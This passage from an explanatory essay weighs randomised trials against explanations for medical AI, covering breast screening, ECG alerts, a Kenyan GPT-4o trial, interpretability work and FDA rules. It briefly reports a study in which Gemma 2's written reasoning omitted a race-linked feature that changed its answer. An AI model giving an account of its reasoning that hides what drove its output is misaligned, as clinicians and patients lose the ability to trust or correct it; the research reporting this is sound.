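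Taj and colleagues found that fewer patients died in four of their nine studies, but three of the four weren't randomised. In one, 19 American hospitals introduced a system that warned nurses when a patient was deteriorating, and deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than at hospitals still waiting for it. That is encouraging, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways too.

### Breast screening in Sweden

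MASAI, one of the largest trials of medical AI, tested software in a national breast screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, covering nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

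The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. These are often aggressive, and some are cancers the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

The researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening is not worse than the standard method by more than a set margin. They set the margin at 20%, and the interval's upper end of 18% is just inside it. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is unlikely to be much worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". The raw count was lower, with 82 missed cases in the AI group against 93 in the standard group, but chance could easily explain the difference.

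The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it is hard to interpret. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, while specificity was 98.5% in both. The percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. If all 76 extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but they fell by much less. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would have been unnecessary. Longer follow-up, including deaths from breast cancer, would help to separate these possibilities.

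The clearest benefit is that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Breast radiologists are scarce, so it is worth having a method that needs far fewer readings and is probably no less safe. MASAI is good evidence for using this software in this way. It can't show how well the software would do without a radiologist, because at least one radiologist read each mammogram.

### Fewer deaths after a heart alert

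The trial that prompted Topol's article is the strongest example for those who defend black boxes by citing acetaminophen. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) covered 39 physicians and 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan. A model used each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of death. In the intervention group, doctors received a warning if the risk was high.

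*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true effect could be substantial or close to nothing. The benefit appeared mainly in patients with high-risk readings (hazard ratio 0.69), as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

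In a secondary result, 0.2% of the high-risk patients in the intervention group died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% in the other group. If the alerts caused that whole difference, they prevented more than nine in ten such deaths, which is hard to believe. The wide confidence interval suggests that there were few such deaths, so chance probably exaggerated the effect.

The researchers say they still don't fully know how the alerts reduced deaths, but high-risk patients received more intensive care when their doctors had the warning. If the alerts work by getting patients into intensive care sooner, a hospital with no spare beds might gain nothing from the same software. Genin and Grote want researchers to investigate this kind of mechanism in every AI trial by finding out which decisions changed and who changed them, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

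Fifty-one trials support acetaminophen's use after surgery, whereas the Taiwanese result comes from one. A different trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested AI readings meant to identify hospital patients whose hearts pump weakly. About the same share of patients died with the software (4.3%) as without it (4.5%). This doesn't contradict the Taiwanese result, because the system had a narrower purpose and deaths weren't the trial's main outcome. But it suggests that hospitals shouldn't expect every AI system that reads electrocardiograms to save lives.

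### When a good detector changes nothing

The largest trial in Ong and colleagues' review, published in 2026, covered more than 1.5 million people in Britain, 92% of all the patients in the 31 trials. In it, Kelshiker and colleagues provided AI stethoscopes and training for routine care and counted new diagnoses of heart failure. The rate was 0.94 times that of the comparison group, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02, so there was no sign that the stethoscopes led doctors to diagnose more heart failure. A trial like this tests the whole effort to introduce a device, so the result alone can't show whether the stethoscope detects heart failure poorly or doctors didn't use it.

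*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes an English trial of screening for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. A model picked out high-risk patients at six practices, and the researchers offered them tests. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related problem in 5.63% of the high-risk patients in the intervention group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The figure was 9.41% among those who actually had the tests, which makes it tempting to explain away the overall result.

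People who accept a test may differ from those who don't, for example because they have noticed palpitations. Comparing only those who accept with the whole control group therefore loses the protection of randomisation, and can't establish that the model works if people turn up. An "intention to treat" analysis is safer because it counts everyone in the group that chance assigned them to. This rule matters at least as much in software trials as in drug trials. When Google tried out a retinal screening system in Thailand, the software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, often because of poor lighting. If a trial had counted only patients with usable photographs, well-equipped clinics, and probably richer patients, would have dominated the AI group.

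### Language models advising clinicians

Thirunavukarasu (2023), in *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?*, argued that only well-designed randomised trials in realistic conditions, not high marks in medical exams, could justify using a language model in care. The largest such trial to date took place in Kenya.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. For 52 of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked the patient's record as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The other 51 used the same record system without GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. A panel of doctors judged whether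 treatment had failed within 14 days, without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the AI, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Adjustment was sensible because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. But because adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, the result is weak evidence that the AI helped.

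The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that the AI would halve treatment failures, which was optimistic. They also assumed a design effect of 1.5. With about 90 patients per clinician, that implies an intra-clinician correlation of about 0.006. This is far below the 0.05 in the earlier example, though low values are common for rare events. They estimate that detecting modest changes in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial's results make a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still quite possible.

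Other results were more favourable. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan as good when the clinician had used the AI. Agweyu and colleagues take this as evidence of better care, but clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the higher ratings may reflect better-written records rather than better care. The average patient in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while running the model cost 4 cents.

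The clinicians often didn't follow the model's advice, and a model can't improve treatment much if clinicians set aside good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert and rated its advice as safe or mostly safe in 918 of them. The clinicians followed it fully in only 195, and the panel thought their response was unjustified in 716.

Clinicians may also accept bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a similar tool in 2024. The model gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these ended up in the clinician's final notes. In 118 other cases, the tool led the clinician to remove a risk that had been in the first draft. The tool probably did more good than harm, but it left some patients worse off, as in the example of the 1,000 patients.

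Two American trials used written cases in place of real patients. In the one Taj and colleagues include, 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnoses with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone did considerably better than either group. In a 2025 trial in *Nature Medicine*, Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors cases about managing patients, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher. The two results are compatible, since doctors may find a model more useful for planning care than for changing a diagnosis they have already made.

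All these models are now old. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and describe their result as a benchmark for its time. A disappointing trial of GPT-4o is therefore poor evidence that current models can't help patients. But a hospital can't assume that a better model will solve the problem, because patients missed some of the benefit when clinicians ignored good advice.

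### Does the help weaken the helper?

Most trials compare doctors with and without the software over a few months. They can't show how years of use affect doctors' own skills, or what happens when the system fails and doctors have to work alone.

Budzyń and colleagues raised this worry in 2025 with a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, they compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced polyp-detecting software. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. If the software caused this drop, it had made doctors noticeably worse at unaided detection within months.

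The study wasn't randomised, though. Patients may have differed between the two periods, or doctors may have reserved the software for patients they thought more likely to have polyps. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) designed a study to look for the same effect, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: without the software, with it, and without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

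| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 is outside that range, though the two studies counted different kinds of polyp. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the evidence about them is limited.

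The Norwegian study is the better designed of the two, and it makes a rapid, universal loss of skill look unlikely. It doesn't address Genin and Grote's more serious concern, that doctors who train with the software from the beginning may never acquire the skill. Researchers would have to follow trainees for years to find out.

Loss of skill would also distort later trials. If doctors who are used to the software become worse at working without it, a trial that switches it off for half their patients will show a large benefit, partly because the software had weakened their skills. Researchers can guard against this by including doctors who have never used it.

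### After the trial ends

Distribution shift can make a system less accurate after it has passed a good trial. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert because the arrival of COVID-19 patients had caused too many false alarms. The false alarms were easy to notice because they interrupted people, but missed cases are much harder to notice.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, ten of whom have a disease, and the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. The model now misses three patients instead of one. Nobody could distinguish that from bad luck, and the clinic might not learn about the missed patients until they became ill. The MASAI researchers needed two years of follow-up to count interval cancers among 106,000 women. A screening programme that monitored its software by counting interval cancers would take about as long to notice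 a problem.

Hospitals can watch for earlier signs, such as a change in the share of patients the model flags or in how often doctors overrule it. These checks take little effort, but they can't show whether the model is failing or the patients have changed. Hospitals can learn more by having experts review a random sample of cases every month, including patients the model cleared.

A decision support system also becomes harder to monitor when it works. If an alert leads doctors to save patients who would have died, the records will show high-risk patients surviving, and the model's predictions will look wrong. A model retrained on those records could repeat the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. The hospital could avoid this by continuing to withhold alerts for a small random group of patients, so that it can still compare outcomes with and without alerts. But few ethics committees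 would allow this if the first trial showed that the alerts save lives.

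## What would an explanation add to a good trial result?

In 2021 the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues cited acetaminophen in an article warning against reliance on explanations of medical AI. In the same passage, they asked researchers to evaluate AI as they evaluate drugs, in randomised trials. The philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes the passage in *The AI/ML Wars*, a post on the blog Error Statistics.

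Even after a decision-support system has passed a good trial for a clearly defined use, an explanation might help researchers find faults the trial missed, help clinicians use the system better, or give patients reasons they are owed. How well it does any of these depends partly on whether people can understand the model itself or have only a post hoc account of it.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) why the most accurate model was never used on patients.

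That model was a neural network. On one data set, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers also tried a less accurate program that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often, but only because they had received intensive care.

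Nobody saw this rule inside the neural network. The researchers assumed the network had learned it too, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthma data. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same rule, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

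Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible kind of interpretable model. It adds up a separate score for each fact about the patient, plus a few scores for pairs of facts:

log odds of death = baseline + score for age + score for asthma + score for temperature + …

A doctor can look at each score as a graph. The baseline log odds are about −2.2, or a 10% chance of death. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1, and being 86 years old adds about 0.35. A patient with both, and otherwise average, would have log odds of −0.85, or a 30% chance of death.

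The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. It predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as well, perhaps because they too get treatment sooner. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a conference talk, the researchers now believe that the old network had learned similar things about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had suspected this in the 1990s because the readable program had no rules about either condition, so the team had been right to worry about faults they couldn't see.

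London replies that the model correctly ranked asthma patients as low risk under standard care, which was the only risk the records could be used to estimate. The problem went well beyond asthma because treatment had affected every patient's outcome. Such a model might still identify patients who need more than the usual care.

Caruana accepts much of this. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), he calls the original model correct for a health insurer but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. The remaining disagreement is about how a hospital would discover the problem. Asking what the data recorded, as London recommends, takes little effort and would have raised the general worry about treatment, but it wouldn't have identified chest pain as one of the affected conditions. A trial might have revealed the danger eventually, but only after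 doctors had sent some patients with chest pain home, and it might still have missed the danger if there were few such patients.

An explanation of a model can mislead people. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* warns health workers that an explanation describes the model, not the world. Someone who saw the asthma score without knowing about intensive care might conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. The researchers spotted the error because they already had some medical knowledge.

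### A hospital's mark on an X-ray

A network that reads images has no score for asthma that anyone can look up, so researchers have to find its shortcuts in other ways. In one of the best-documented cases, published in 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. It had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana.

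Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Predicting pneumonia solely from where an X-ray came from would have given an AUC of 0.86 on the combined images. Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify the source of each image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for those two institutions. Heat maps showed that its predictions drew on the corners of the images, where technicians place a small metal marker. The pneumonia network could have used the marker too, but this doesn't show how much it did.

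The researchers needed both the test in Indiana, which showed that something was wrong, and the heat maps, which suggested what it was. A trial run only at the original hospitals could easily have missed the problem, because the shortcut works there.

Heat maps are less dependable when nobody knows what to look for. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) acknowledges two findings by Julius Adebayo and colleagues. In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained networks. The other found that post hoc explanations may fail to reveal a shortcut that researchers don't already suspect. A clean heat map is therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

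### Looking inside the network

Some researchers try to read a network's internal activity, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They look for the activity that represents a particular fact, change it, and see whether the output changes. Pharmacologists do something similar when they breed mice without a certain receptor and check whether acetaminophen still works.

In 2025 Hiba Ahsan and colleagues applied these methods to language models performing medical tasks. They found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in a few middle layers. By replacing the activity there, they could change the patient's gender in a case history the model was writing, and the model's estimate of a patient's risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out and harder to alter.

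Ahsan and Byron Wallace followed this with a study of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into many features that people can try to name. One feature became active at the words "African American" and also at "incarceration". When the researchers strengthened it, the model estimated a higher chance that a patient would become belligerent. The model's written reasoning didn't mention race.

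A hospital would want to know about such a fault, and a trial that reported only average outcomes might not reveal it. Adjusting the feature to correct the fault reduced bias in simple tests but helped little in more realistic medical tasks.

Knowing about NAPQI helped doctors much more than this, because it led them to an antidote that protects nearly everyone who receives it early. That knowledge also applies to every human liver, whereas a feature in one model may have no counterpart in the version that replaces it a few months later. So far, research on model internals resembles the work on acetaminophen's pain relief more than the work on its toxicity, because experimenters have found parts that matter but not a complete account or a reliable treatment.

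Hospitals have some remedies that a poisoned patient lacks. They can switch the AI system off, or run the same record twice with only the patient's race changed and compare the answers. This comparison can reveal some kinds of discrimination without anyone looking inside the model. Methods that examine the model's internals would be most valuable for finding faults that nobody thought to test for, but that ability is also the hardest to demonstrate.

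### Real and ersatz understanding

Unlike researchers who look for faults in a system, doctors who use it every day have to decide whether to believe its answer about the patient in front of them. Developers often offer a post hoc explanation to help, but Babic, Gerke and colleagues think it usually makes matters worse.

Their objection is based on how these explanations work. Developers train the opaque model on patients' data, then fit a second, simpler model to its predictions and use the simpler model to say which facts counted most. The opaque model still makes the decision. As Cynthia Rudin has also pointed out, the simpler model can't match it perfectly, or the opaque model would be unnecessary. Even when both models give the same answer for a patient, they may reach it in different ways.

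Babic and colleagues argue that a post hoc explanation gives the doctor "ersatz understanding," meaning that she feels she understands the system better but doesn't. They add that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a quite different explanation, and that people readily turn fragments of an explanation into a convincing story. They have no such objection to interpretable models, where the explanation is the model itself. They also accept that post hoc methods can help researchers generate ideas to test, but they oppose requiring a post hoc explanation for every medical device.

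They would rather let doctors change a system's inputs and watch the output. A doctor could ask what the risk would be if the patient were ten years younger, or if a doubtful test result were normal. This doesn't reveal how the model works, but each answer comes from the model itself, not an imitation of it.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend post hoc explanations without denying that they are approximations. They argue that scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false, and that doctors trust colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. They judge an explanation by whether it gives doctors a "functional understanding", such as the ability to predict how the output would change if the patient were different. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which some explanations improved that ability.

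This answers the claim that an approximate explanation must be useless. But if explanations are meant to improve decisions and needn't be faithful, researchers have to test whether decisions improve, just as they test the system's predictions. A heat map then becomes part of the intervention, and a developer can't assume that adding one is harmless.

### When the advice is wrong

The experiments so far give no general answer. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring rely on a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw heat maps as well as the AI's answer were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the answer alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

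In a harder test in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice they received came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for instance, diagnose pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which in the biased cases highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease.

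The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The difference was 2.3 points before rounding (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heat maps might have helped somewhat or done nothing. They didn't protect clinicians from most of the harm, even though the clues were on the screen.

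A newer experiment tested explanations written by a language model by having primary care physicians and people without medical training diagnose skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes it. The table compares how accuracy changed in these experiments.

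| People and advice | AI answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | up 2.9 points | up 4.4 points |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model | down 11.3 points | down 9.1 points |
| Lay people, correct advice | smaller gain | up 13.4% |
| Lay people, wrong advice | down 14.6% | down 21.1% |
| Primary care physicians, overall | up 25.8% | up 17.7% |

The explanations made lay people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident in wrong answers, even when the explanations were deliberately poor. Physicians were harder to mislead, and the explanations made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy. But the physicians who read them had a better sense of when they were right, which could help a doctor decide when to order another test or ask a colleague.

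The form of the explanation may account for some of the disagreement between studies. When a heat map highlights a lesion, a radiologist can check the spot herself, but a fluent paragraph gives a lay reader little to check. The study of Gemma 2 is another reason for caution about written explanations, because the model's account of its reasoning left out the factor that the researchers knew had changed its answer.

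Developers can also make people think before accepting an answer. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring suggest making doctors record their own judgement first, or showing them several possible answers. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such "cognitive forcing" reduced overreliance on AI more than ordinary explanations did. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so busy hospitals might switch those off.

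### Could a less accurate system do more good?

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that a hospital might help patients more by choosing an interpretable system over a more accurate opaque one, because an accurate answer doesn't help if the doctor ignores it. They cite research on "algorithmic aversion", the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts are especially prone to this, and people are more prone to it when they can't see how the program works.

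An invented example shows how this could outweigh a difference in accuracy. Suppose doctors make the right decision for 75% of patients when they work alone or ignore a system's advice, and match the system's accuracy when they follow it.

| Per 1,000 patients | Opaque system | Interpretable system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system | 95% | 90% |
| Patients for whom doctors follow it | 600 | 900 |
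| Right decisions when they follow it | 570 | 810 |
| Right decisions when they ignore it | 300 | 75 |
| All right decisions | 870 | 885 |

The interpretable system does better only because doctors trust it so much more. If they followed the opaque system for more than 675 patients, it would do better. The example also assumes that doctors ignore advice at random. If they could tell which answers were wrong, ignoring some of the advice would help.

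The argument could be right, and London leaves room for it, but the evidence that interpretability changes doctors' behaviour in this way is limited. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring mention one study in which post hoc explanations didn't increase trust, and another in which explanations with no real content increased it as much as genuine ones. Neither study compared an interpretable medical system with an opaque one. A hospital could settle the question for a particular task by randomising doctors to use one system or the other and comparing their patients' outcomes.

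Some doctors may also care less about accuracy than developers expect. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe interviews with pathologists, some of whom wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas of a slide. They planned to check those areas themselves, so a few false alarms didn't matter much. Missed areas would be more dangerous, because a pathologist who trusts the program may not look there.

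### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

The argument so far depends on hospitals having to give up some accuracy to get a model they can read. Rudin denies that they must in much of medicine, especially where the data are meaningful items such as age, blood pressure and test results. The pneumonia study supports her view. The table shows the AUC of five methods on the pneumonia records and on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

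| Method | Can people read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Separate scores added together | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| The same, with pairs of facts | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The interpretable model that used pairs of facts was the best on pneumonia and practically tied with the best on readmission. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records, so it would have roughly matched the interpretable model there.

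The readmission model is only partly interpretable, though, because nobody can keep all 4,456 of its terms in mind. Caruana and colleagues suggest showing a doctor only the terms that matter most for each patient. For one high-risk patient, these included 19 hospital stays in the past year. This is still better than a post hoc explanation, because the terms shown are ones the model actually adds up, but a fault could go unnoticed for years among the thousands that nobody reads.

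Babic and colleagues expect accuracy to fall if regulators require explainable models for scans or genetic sequences, where the data have a huge number of dimensions and no single pixel means anything on its own. Rudin and a co-author point to image networks with built-in constraints that make them easier to interpret with little loss of accuracy. IDx-DR is a partial example because it has separate detectors for signs of eye disease. No comparable alternative exists for a language model that answers open-ended medical questions.

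Blackman and Veerapen argue mathematically that explainability can never improve accuracy. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable algorithm can't be better than the best algorithm overall. This is true, but it doesn't help a hospital much in choosing a model. The best explainable algorithm could be just as accurate, and developers don't find the best possible algorithm in either group. They have limited data, and a very flexible model may fit the quirks of those data and do worse elsewhere, as the X-ray network did in Indiana. Restricting the model can prevent some of these mistakes, and being able to read it can reveal others. Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers have other ways to prevent overfitting and that such cases concern particular models, but hospitals are also choosing among particular models.

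Mayo's blog post quotes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Defenders of the acetaminophen argument could accept this without giving up much, since the rule still allows an opaque system that is clearly better. The rule would require developers to build a serious interpretable alternative and report how well it performed. Mayo reasonably asks how they would establish equal performance. Results on stored data wouldn't be enough, for the same reasons that they aren't enough to validate a system.

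### What a doctor should be able to tell a patient

An explanation might be worth having for reasons besides better outcomes. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Berman Chan argues that doctors owe patients effective care that respects their dignity and autonomy, and that they can't provide it unless they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations. He bases these duties on the American Medical Association's code of ethics.

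Chan says a patient may refuse to believe a frightening diagnosis, and a doctor who can explain how she reached it has a better chance of persuading him to start treatment. Someone choosing between treatments needs to know why the doctor favours one, because an opaque system may rank them by expected length of life when the patient cares more about avoiding pain. A patient with unpleasant side effects is more likely to continue if he understands why the treatment is worth it. Chan cites evidence that patients follow treatment better when doctors answer their questions. That research concerned ordinary consultations, so it doesn't show that patients would stop treatment because an algorithm was opaque.

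Chan allows doctors to use AI as a co-pilot whose suggestions they can confirm. He also allows opaque advice for patients in desperate situations. If the usual treatments have failed, the possible benefit may outweigh the lack of an explanation, provided the patient agrees. He compares this with the use of experimental therapies.

After reviewing the debate, Blackman and Veerapen argue instead that an opaque diagnosis interferes with informed consent no more than several accepted parts of medicine do. Informed consent has never required patients to know how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits, which is why doctors can prescribe lithium even though its mechanism is not fully understood. Doctors also treat idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and make some diagnoses by ruling out everything else. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients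 have at least one symptom that nobody explains to them in biological terms.

The comparison with idiopathic disease is only partly convincing. A doctor who diagnoses such a disease may not know what caused it, but she can usually say which findings led her to the diagnosis. She can't do this when the diagnosis comes from an opaque system.

They also argue that an explanation is unnecessary whatever the doctor knows. If she has other evidence, she can use it to explain her decision, and if she has none, she couldn't judge the system's explanation anyway. This leaves out the difficult case, where she has some evidence but not enough to decide. Suppose she is undecided about a biopsy until the system reports a high risk. She can explain everything about her decision except why the system rated the risk as high. She can still tell the patient that a tested program gave that rating, how often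 it is right, and that it doesn't explain its ratings. Many patients would find that sufficient, but some would want a second opinion before agreeing to the biopsy.

### Contesting a decision and answering for it

Blackman and Veerapen oppose autonomous black boxes, which make decisions without a clinician. They find the objections from fairness and fundamental rights convincing in this case, because the patient has nobody who can give reasons or reconsider. They think that as long as a clinician decides, the patient can question her and appeal against her decision.

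Much then depends on whether the clinician really makes the decision. Stier doubts it, and in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased advice made clinicians considerably less accurate than they were alone. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They use this research to argue that explanations won't enable doctors to correct the AI, but it weakens their own reliance on a doctor's judgement as the safeguard at least as much.

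Their line would also rule out IDx-DR, to the extent that it is opaque, because it sends patients to a specialist without a doctor checking the photographs. That seems too strict. A patient who gets a positive result sees an eye doctor, who can overturn it. Patients whom the software wrongly clears are worse off, since they have no reason to object, but an explanation wouldn't help them much, and regular repeat screening would help them more. How easily someone can correct a mistake is probably a better guide than whether a clinician was present when the system made it.

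Babic and colleagues generally put trials ahead of explanations, but they make an exception for decisions about scarce resources, where a trial can't show that the policy is fair. If a system used predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would want an interpretable model from the start and would accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a fair procedure. If nobody knows how much weight the system gives to age, a patient can't argue that it gives too much.

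After something goes wrong, people also want to know who was responsible. Babic and colleagues accept that an interpretable model makes it easier to trace an error. A post hoc explanation may confuse the investigation, because it comes from a second model that didn't make the decision. Some lawyers and ethicists worry that a court might blame doctors either for following bad advice they had no way to question or for rejecting good advice without being able to say what was wrong with it.

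Blackman and Veerapen answer that a court should ask whether the doctor decided reasonably with the information she had, since good decisions sometimes have bad results. Following a well-tested system within its intended use could be reasonable even if nobody can explain the output. Experts could examine the developer's training data, validation results and compliance with standards, which may be enough to judge the company. But interpretability affects what we can expect of the doctor. If she could see that a model had lowered its estimate of a patient's risk because he had asthma, and she sent him home anyway, she would share the blame in a way that the user of an opaque model wouldn't.

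### Are human doctors any easier to understand?

Defenders of black-box AI often reply that these demands are unfair because human reasoning is opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people are frequently wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, which hides how little they know about how they made their decisions. London makes a similar point about clinical judgement. If doctors often construct their explanations after deciding, it seems inconsistent to trust them but reject a machine because it is opaque.

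The charge of a double standard works against anyone who demands a complete and accurate account of how an AI system reached its answer, because no doctor can give such an account of her own reasoning. It is weaker against people who want a justification. A doctor can have good grounds for a decision even if they weren't what moved her, and a patient can examine those grounds. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring give the example of a manager who turns down a project for lack of money when his real worry is about his own position. Lack of money may be a good reason, but because it wasn't his real one, he would still say no if the money arrived. The reasons doctors invent and the reasons in a post hoc explanation are unreliable in the same way.

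A doctor can at least answer follow-up questions, reconsider, and lose her licence if her reasons are bad enough. Her mistakes also tend to be familiar ones that colleagues know to look for. Stier points out that image software has confused a squirrel with a sea lion, an error no person would make. A fault in a widely used model can also affect patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, while one doctor's errors affect her own patients. These differences justify some extra scrutiny of software, though they are reasons for testing and monitoring as much as for explanations.

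Software is easier to test for discrimination than a doctor is. Researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing only the race, age or accent recorded in the patient's notes. A doctor would remember the case and guess the purpose of the test. An unexplained model that has passed such checks may protect patients from discrimination better than a doctor who sincerely explains that race played no part in her decision.

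## Do regulators ask for trials, explanations or both?

Companies in the United States and Europe can sell most decision-support software without a randomised trial showing that it helps patients. Regulators in both places also allow opaque models. Explanation matters most in American law, where software may be exempt from FDA review if a doctor can check its advice.

### An exemption for advice that doctors can check

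Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, describe the Act as expressly stripping the FDA of jurisdiction over certain kinds of medical software. Decision support qualifies only if it meets four conditions, which the agency interprets in its current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

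1. The software doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
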